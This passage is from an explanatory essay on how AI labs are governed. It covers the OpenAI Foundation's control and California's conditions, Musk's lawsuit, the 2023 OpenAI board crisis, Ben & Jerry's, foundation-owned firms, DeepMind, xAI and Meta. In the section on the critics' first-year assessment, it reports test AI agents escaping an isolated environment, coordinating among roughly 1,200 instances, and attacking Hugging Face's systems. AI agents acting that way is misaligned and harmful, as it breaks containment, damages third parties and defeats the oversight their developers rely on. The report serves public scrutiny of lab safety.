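Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT could switch to another model if OpenAI delayed a release, so its chief executive has little to gain from a rushed release. But an investor in OpenAI's suppliers profits when OpenAI grows. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, puts Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras.

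The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. He is an alignment researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

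That day, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He also asked people not to read his appointment as an endorsement or a criticism, and to judge AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

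The *Report Card* says the timing was more like a public relations move than proactive governance. OpenAI had disclosed a serious safety failure seven weeks earlier. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest the day before, as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted. But OpenAI could have met the condition with someone much less likely to cause trouble, by moving one of its existing directors off the company's board, as it had said it would.

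Christiano's appointment gave the safety committee at least two members who can read a technical evaluation for themselves, an advantage over Anthropic's trust. But he has only one of the 11 votes on the board that can replace the company's directors.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk contributed about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He sued in federal court in August 2024 and asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the restructuring before trial.

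In March 2025 the judge rejected several of Musk's arguments, including that OpenAI's directors had a financial interest in the deal they were approving. Fortune (2025) reported that she did not rule on whether this was true. She held that neither Musk nor fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis had standing to complain about it, because neither was still involved in OpenAI. If a co-founder who gave $38 million can't bring such a claim, an ordinary member of the public has very little chance, which is why attorneys general matter so much.

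Musk's claim that Altman and others had breached a charitable trust went to trial in the spring of 2026. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his money for one purpose and used it for another. Weeks before the trial, he said he would also ask the court to remove Altman as chief executive, and OpenAI objected that this last-minute change raised many new issues (Perlman 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's own lab, xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

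The May 2026 verdict did not change OpenAI's structure. Altman kept his job, and the Foundation kept its Class N stock under the October 2025 terms. The case did not decide whether the Foundation's directors have put the mission first since then, or whether the attorneys general could enforce their conditions in court. Musk had sued more than a year before those conditions existed, and neither state brought the case. The California memorandum also provides that its terms don't determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

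The trial was still useful to outsiders because OpenAI's directors had to testify. Kolter said his committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. This is the best evidence so far that the committee uses its power. But his testimony doesn't show which models were delayed, for how long, or at what cost, and the company may have agreed easily because the delays were short.

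### The critics' first-year assessment

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through 20 of the conditions and rated OpenAI's compliance with each.

| Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The group found no clear breach of any condition, but it could confirm full compliance with only five. For eight others it had to presume compliance, often because the evidence is private. Two conditions were not yet due. One was the appointment of a second independent director, which OpenAI made soon afterwards, and the other was the company's first annual report on its progress toward the mission.

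The three potential breaches concern the mission-only rule, the independence of the company's directors, and the company's duty to give the Foundation staff and other resources. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Its announced hires worked on grants and operations, and the critics found no sign that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A charity doesn't need to do safety research to supervise a lab, but part-time directors would find it hard to check the company's work without their own staff.

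The critics' main evidence on the mission-only rule is a failure OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were behind the attack.

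This shows poor safety decisions, but not that anyone made them for money. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models and when it releases them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its members had heard about the earlier escapes. If they hadn't, their power to halt releases was no use against an accident during testing. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. According to the *Report Card*, California's attorney general is also investigating.

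Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. It removed the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time of the restructuring. Fortune (2026) quoted Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor, who took this as evidence that the company was giving up safety for profit, and the *Report Card* makes a similar complaint. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on this point. That rating has stronger legal support, because the certificate of incorporation sets the purpose that binds the directors, and the attorneys general required that purpose to stay the same.

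Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made a broader objection, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever made the company follow its values. Kolter's testimony about the two delays has since provided some such evidence. But the Foundation is not known to have removed a company director or vetoed a transaction since the recapitalization.

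### OpenAI's case for the structure

OpenAI argues that the new structure lets it raise capital and recruit staff while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The attorneys general's conditions give this claim some support, because they bar the board from considering profit when it decides whether a product is safe, a restriction few companies have.

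The financial argument is that the nonprofit now benefits directly from OpenAI's growth. Its old right to profits above investors' caps might have been worth nothing for decades, but its shares have value today. After OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, Not For Private Gain estimated that the Foundation's stake had fallen to about 22%, worth about $190 billion. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion of that within a year. The critics point out that this is about 0.5% of its wealth, while US law requires a private foundation to spend 5%.

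The stake also gives the Foundation, which is meant to guard OpenAI's mission, a reason to care about the share price. If a long delay to a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. A director could sincerely regard that as a loss to humanity. Anthropic's trust has no such stake in Anthropic.

The Foundation's warrant adds to this, because it will give the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain worries that this could encourage the Foundation to favor speed when caution would be safer for the public. The long period weakens that concern somewhat, because OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on the price at the end. A six-month delay in 2026 might not change that number, but a permanent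 limit on what OpenAI could sell might make the warrant worthless.

### Control without the equity

The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose OpenAI's board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that the Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. The California memorandum also ties control to the Class N stock and doesn't require the Foundation to hold a minimum amount of other shares.

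Bracy argues that this is a danger to investors because, after a sale, a charity with no money at stake and a duty to put its mission before the share price would control the company. She wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses such risks.

Selling its OpenAI shares could help the Foundation serve the mission. With $190 billion in cash or other companies' shares, it could delay a model without hurting its own grants. It would resemble Anthropic's trust, except that it would also be one of the richest charities in the world. Its directors would still have personal business ties.

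But a sale would make it easier for investors to remove directors. Removal takes two-thirds of all the stock, so without the Foundation's 26%, investors need 90% of the rest. If the Foundation sold its shares to investors who wanted faster growth, the opponents of a cautious director could reach two-thirds without Microsoft. They could then remove up to three of the company's nine directors a year. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but it might have trouble finding good people for a job they could lose within months.

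Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Foundation's powers when OpenAI goes public, and removing them by charter amendment would require the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the IPO. It is less clear whether the contract will survive, because investors and the public have never seen its terms.

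## When mission guardians used their power: Ben and Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both have legal authority, meaning a court would uphold their right to make certain decisions. Practical power is the ability to get the intended result after everyone else has reacted. Suppose the charity for deaf people gets Ines's board to dismiss her for cutting corners on testing. A rival then offers jobs to all 50 of her engineers, who say they will leave unless she returns. No court would overturn the dismissal, but the charity may have to either accept her return or lose all the engineers.

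Two boards with a duty to a mission have openly defied their companies' investors, and both lost most of what they were fighting for. The board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's did so in 2021, and OpenAI's board did so in 2023.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million and let it keep an independent board to guide its social and political identity, according to Israel Hayom's *Ben & Jerry's clash with Unilever makes Israel a test case* (2022). Fried and Reiter write that Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another, so Unilever couldn't replace the majority even though it owned every share.

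Under the deal, the Ben and Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff reported. Nobody had settled which side would prevail when a decision affected both the social mission and sales.

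For two decades, Unilever and the Ben and Jerry's board kept their disputes private, and the board sometimes won. By its own account, the board objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

### The decision on Israeli sales

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and his sales extended to Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger kept selling there. The board could end sales in the West Bank only by ending Zinger's business in Israel as well. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end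 of 2022.

The announcement also said the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that sentence against the board's wishes. The people who ran the company's website worked for him, so the directors couldn't remove the sentence. They sent NBC their own statement instead.

Fried and Reiter think the Ben & Jerry's board exceeded its authority. The charter calls the social mission "nonpartisan", and the company had sold ice cream in Israel for more than 30 years. The board's right to block uses of the trademark gave it a stronger argument. The two sides later settled, so no court decided the point.

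### What it cost Unilever

More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel. New York's state pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever stock, and other states sold theirs too. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the states' total sales at almost $1 billion, which was less than 1% of Unilever's market value. Zinger sued, as did some shareholders and Israeli customers, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

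The effect on the share price is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott. Unilever published disappointing results the same week, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its profits. Gioino's longer period also includes Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022, which shareholders strongly disliked.

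The investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement two months later. The boycott was one of several complaints against Jope, so it probably contributed to his departure but was not the main cause.

### How Unilever overrode the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the business outright, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand's name. His license had only six months left, but he could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely.

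The board sued a few days later, arguing that the sale violated the 2000 merger agreement, as Fortune (2022) reported. The sale had already closed, and a judge refused in August to suspend it while the case continued. But the board still had some bargaining power. Under a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, according to Fortune (2024). In 2023 Unilever also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. Together these promises were worth at least $25 million.

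Opinions differ on who won. In *Ben & Jerry's settles lawsuit, freezes out Israel*, Abunimah (2022) considers the outcome a win for supporters of Palestinian rights, since Ben & Jerry's itself no longer did business in Israel. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is the stronger view, because the directors went to court to stop the arrangement that resulted. But the board had also wanted to separate the company from those sales, and it partly succeeded.

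The settlement didn't last. Mittal chose groups that supported a boycott of Israel, Unilever refused to pay them, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024. By then Unilever had announced it would spin off its ice cream brands, which became a separate listed firm, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025.

Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they wouldn't sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. If they lose, Unilever may have been able to remove them all along. Fried and Reiter reply that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if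 Unilever couldn't.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much broader authority. It controlled the whole for-profit arm, which warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023 the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman.

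| November 2023 | What the board did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive | Brockman resigned; Microsoft, which had a few minutes' notice, publicly backed the new leadership |
| 18 | Came under pressure to reverse its decision | Microsoft and other investors, led by Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return |
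| 19 | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch | Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues |
| 20 | Lost the support of Sutskever, who said he regretted his part | About 700 of 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned; Murati and Sutskever both signed |
| 21 | Agreed to reinstate Altman | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed |

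During the negotiations, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told the directors that their duty couldn't be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible statement of the nonprofit's legal purpose, because the mission didn't require OpenAI to survive, but it gave the company's 770 employees little reason to stay.

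### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

Many of those employees were about to sell shares to a group of investors led by Thrive, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. The Information reported that three former employees who had planned to take part now expected no sale, or a lower price. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors had planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock. If current employees had sold all of it in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million.

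The sale gave most of the staff a financial reason to want Altman back, even though none of them had a vote on who ran the company. Thrive, as the buyer, had the same interest. Employees didn't necessarily sign the letter for money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had told them very little about why it had acted.

Microsoft made the threat to leave much more credible. It had the computing power OpenAI's researchers needed, and within 24 hours of the dismissal it had done the legal work to set up a subsidiary that could hire them, according to The American Bazaar. California Insider reported that Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission. If the board had held out, the same people might have built the same technology inside Microsoft, without a nonprofit in control.

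Nobody legally overruled OpenAI's directors. Microsoft couldn't vote them out, and the employees could only resign. The directors gave in because otherwise they would soon have controlled a company with almost no staff.

### What the 2026 trial added

Most of the participants testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Their testimony about the dismissal was mostly about honesty, though early press accounts had often presented it as a clash between safety and commerce. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candor and his resistance to oversight, according to Newsday. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

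Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley said she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure worked only if the chief executive kept the board informed, and the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

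The directors had prepared badly. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that, by Toner's account, the board hadn't heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. During the crisis the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which Toner thought was worth considering.

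Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used that phrase for the board's conduct. He said he couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors, and that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google. People Matters reported that McCauley had the impression Nadella wanted the old leadership back, and that Nadella denied demanding it. Both accounts could be true, because an offer to hire the whole company put pressure on the board whether or not Nadella demanded their return.

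Microsoft then influenced the choice of new directors. During the crisis, Nadella had already signaled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). GeekWire reported his testimony that he had objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, and had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The directors let OpenAI's largest investor comment on candidates who would be responsible for resisting investors.

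### Fried and Reiter's argument

Critics of mission guardians usually worry that they will give in to investors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that guardians may also do too much. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company can't reward guardians for achieving it in the way it can reward managers for profits.
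2. Guardians who choose their own successors, and whom investors can't remove, answer to nobody. They may therefore make decisions that cost investors a great deal.
3. Those decisions can also defeat the mission as the guardians themselves understand it.
4. Guardians will avoid unreasonable decisions if a large enough majority of investors can end their power.
5. A termination right therefore makes a guardian safer for investors, and less likely to damage its own mission.

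Fried and Reiter call the combined danger in the second and third steps "Ben & Jerry's risk". They don't claim that guardians always cause such harm, and they accept that a termination right makes guardians more likely to do too little.

The first step is sound, although judges and central bankers also do open-ended work without payment by results. The second step is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's directors were legally accountable to nobody but lasted only five days against employees and investors who had no right to remove them. OpenAI's investors risked heavy losses during those five days but came out well, since the share sale resumed at the same $86 billion valuation. Unilever's shareholders lost money, though probably less than the headline figures.

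The third step has better support. Altman kept his job, and three of the four directors who tried to remove him lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience. OpenAI dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024, including hers. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seems to have reduced it overall.

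But we can't observe what would have happened if the board had done nothing. Safety researchers had left OpenAI before, including those who founded Anthropic in 2021. The commercial pressure that changed the company after 2023 was already strong by then. The dismissal probably sped up the change, but it's unlikely to have been the only cause.

### Three companies are a small sample

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit. Two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, gave investors no termination right, and both arrangements broke down publicly. Even if only half of such arrangements broke down, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of these did. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted about 21 years before it failed publicly, longer than many ordinary companies survive.

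Anthropic is the only company on the other side of the comparison, and its trust had barely started to use its power. The trust first had a majority on the board in April 2026, and Fried and Reiter's paper is dated May 3, so we can't learn much about the termination right from the absence of a crisis by then. Fried accepts that the design is untested, telling Gioino that others might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years.

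### A guardian that investors can remove

The fourth step matters most for AI labs. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity really is at risk, because investors would share the danger or fear public criticism and government intervention. On this view, investors would end a guardian's power only if the guardian had behaved unreasonably.

But people will often disagree about whether a danger is real. Suppose safety tests suggest a 2% chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe, and a year's delay would cost $50 billion. The guardians might think the delay is plainly justified, while investors might think the tests are unreliable and the guardians unreasonable. A lab needs a guardian most in a case like this, but guardians who expect to lose their powers may never ask for the delay, as the 2024 critic of Anthropic's trust pointed out.

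If Unilever had held a termination right over Ben & Jerry's independent board, it could have abolished the board whenever it liked, because it owned all of the company and could have met any supermajority requirement by itself. The board would then probably not have announced the boycott, but it might not have saved the Waterbury factory either.

Within a day of Altman's firing, OpenAI's main investors wanted him back. A termination right would have given them an orderly way to bring him back, without nearly the whole staff threatening to leave. That would have protected the investors' money but not the mission, because the directors would still have lost. If the right had deterred the directors from firing him, OpenAI might have kept its safety researchers longer, but under a chief executive the board didn't trust.

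A termination right therefore mainly protects investors. It helps the mission only when the guardians are wrong, or when they would lose anyway and do damage by fighting. How much it weakens a guardian depends on who can use it. At Anthropic the right still exists, though the founders can probably block its use for now.

### Whether the 2023 board simply did it badly

Another explanation for the outcome at OpenAI is that the directors had enough authority but used it badly. They could have written up their reasons, found a successor who would stay, and waited a few weeks for the share sale to close. Their first interim chief executive signed the letter against them within three days. Nadella might still have sided with Altman after a proper explanation, but he would have had less reason to call the board amateurish.

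The directors had a reason for secrecy, though. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected anything. Consulting Microsoft or senior staff would probably have alerted him. A board that doesn't trust its chief executive has few ways to prepare to dismiss him, because the people it needs to consult work for him or do business with him.

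Better preparation might have changed the result, but the directors would still have faced Microsoft's offer. They would probably have had a better chance of winning a smaller dispute, such as one over delaying a model, because few employees would have resigned over it.

Ben & Jerry's directors also made a tactical mistake by announcing their decision more than 17 months before Zinger's license ran out, which gave Unilever plenty of time to get around it. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their own power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

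### The record of foundation-owned companies

Foundations have controlled large European companies for more than a century, especially in Denmark and Germany. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are Danish examples. No shareholder can remove such a foundation's board, so if guardians who answer to no owners inevitably did harm, we would expect these companies to do badly.

Thomsen and Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) compared companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations performed no worse than the rest. Later research by Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often, and have about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

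The survival figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because founders tend to give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Even so, the studies are good evidence that a board with no owners above it can supervise a business competently for decades.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's management. Companies with more separation performed better financially, probably because a separate foundation board can judge managers as an owner would, without having to defend decisions it helped to make. By that measure, the large overlap between the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board is a weakness.

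Fried and Reiter argue that this record should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists partly to give the company a stable base and partly to fund research and humanitarian work with the company's profits, so its interests are much the same as other shareholders'. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to stop OpenAI from selling a profitable product. Fried and Reiter make the same point about Hershey, the American chocolate maker, which is controlled by a charitable trust that supports a school.

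They are right about the difference. The European record doesn't show that guardians will give up profits for a mission, because these foundations have seldom had to. But it weakens any general claim that guardians whom investors can't remove are dangerous. The danger arises when mission and profit conflict and the guardians misjudge what they can achieve.

Hershey's trustees controlled most of the company's votes and, like its investors, wanted to sell it in 2002, but a public official stopped them. When the trustees announced the plan that July, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The town of Hershey feared for its jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, got a court to block the sale temporarily. The trustees then abandoned it, and the price fell to $65. Klick and Sitkoff estimate in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008)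 that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

**Novo Nordisk in 2025.** The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the company's votes but only 28% of its shares. Between mid-2024 and October 2025 the share price fell by well over half as the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted to replace much of the company's board at once, but the board preferred a more gradual change. When they couldn't agree, the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced they would leave. In November shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board as well, and the foundation's votes alone were enough to decide the election.

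The foundation succeeded within weeks and faced none of the obstacles that defeated OpenAI's directors. It had a replacement ready, a former chief executive of the company, and had explained publicly that the old board had reacted too slowly in the United States. No rival was offering to hire the entire staff. Because the foundation was trying to restore profits, other investors had little reason to organize against it, though some worried about its growing control.

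The change also left Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the board it is supposed to supervise. That is much less separation than Hansmann and Thomsen's results support, and if the new strategy fails, the foundation will have to judge its own chair.

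## Labs without a mission lock

Most frontier labs have no mission guardian. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, calls the structures at Anthropic and OpenAI "uncommon" and lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. A lab without a guardian isn't always exposed to its investors, because at several American labs a founder can outvote all the investors. But nobody with a duty to the public can overrule the founder at those labs.

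### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's power over their lab before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Google bought the London lab in 2014. In the year before the sale, according to 9to5Google, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The companies didn't reveal who sat on the board, though it was rumored to include all three of DeepMind's founders.

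Under the contract, this board could have kept Google from using AGI, which might have been the most valuable thing DeepMind ever made. But Google controlled everything short of AGI, and someone would have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. It is also unclear who could have sued if Google had ignored the contract, because after the sale Google owned DeepMind, the other party to it.

DeepMind's founders evidently wanted more protection, because they later negotiated with Google for legal autonomy. The options included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in late April 2021.

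DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. DeepMind's founders could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the technology and most of the staff. A founder who wants a charity to control the price of her hearing aids should insist on it before she sells her company, while the buyer still needs her signature.

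DeepMind got an ethics board instead of autonomy. The board, staffed mostly by Google executives, would review DeepMind's work. Its members work for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can overrule or replace them, though they may care a great deal about safety and may well catch mistakes.

DeepMind still had some informal independence because its co-founder Demis Hassabis ran it. In August 2026 he moved from chief executive to chair. According to *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai and has no separate title as DeepMind's chief. Several engineers told Nolan they feared that the longstanding firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Even if Google is right, autonomy that depends on one respected founder can end when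 he changes jobs, and Google can reduce it without anyone's consent.

Google DeepMind doesn't have to raise money from investors, since Alphabet can fund it from advertising revenue. Other labs' fundraising still affects it. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who co-invented AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that people were leaving partly to get shares in rival labs before those labs went public.

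### xAI's lost benefit status and SpaceX's listing

Elon Musk's lab, xAI, began in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, which requires directors to consider the public as well as shareholders. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment".

In May 2024 xAI amended its charter to end its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, without announcing the change. It raised $6 billion that month, although there is no evidence that investors asked for the change. In November 2024 xAI joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and did so again in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. The change became public in August 2025.

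xAI's own lawyers got its status wrong for months, so the status probably had little effect on how the company made decisions. No person or body was responsible for defending the status, either.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled both companies. In June SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares to the public at $135 each, with trading due to start on June 12, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

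SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%. Most of those votes come from Class B stock, which has ten votes a share. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Musk can elect those five with his Class B shares and the other three with his majority of the general vote. One of the five is Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI.

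Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Before the IPO, fund overseers objected in a letter that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's founders have no such protection, since directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei.

SpaceX's shareholders also have much weaker rights to sue or make proposals:

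- **Lawsuits on the company's behalf** require 3% of the outstanding shares. Musk's shares and those sold in the IPO come to more than 5.6 billion, so 3% of the company was worth at least $22 billion at the offer price. At Anthropic, $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue over how the board balances profit and mission.
- **Most shareholder proposals** require the proposer to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds 17.6% in total, so the proposer has to ask Musk for his support.
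- **Class actions and jury trials** over internal disputes are not available to shareholders under the bylaws, though SpaceX warns that a court might refuse to enforce these terms.

Musk could therefore withhold a profitable model without any risk that investors would vote him out, but his pay gives him little reason to do so. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion shares that he can vote now but keep only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. Those goals are probably too distant to affect when any particular model launches, but the value of the shares he already owns might affect it.

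The IPO also gave SpaceX less financial freedom than Anthropic's did. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had pledged more than three-quarters of the proceeds to repaying debt, including debt held by xAI's investors, and to buying radio spectrum. That left less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If losses continued at that rate, $18 billion would last about a year. If Musk has to raise more money from investors, his votes can't protect him from their terms.

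### Meta and the limits of a founder's votes

Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta. His shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes with roughly an eighth of the equity. He can elect the whole board, which chooses the chief executive. Meta has published a safety framework under which it would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, but Zuckerberg could have the framework rewritten.

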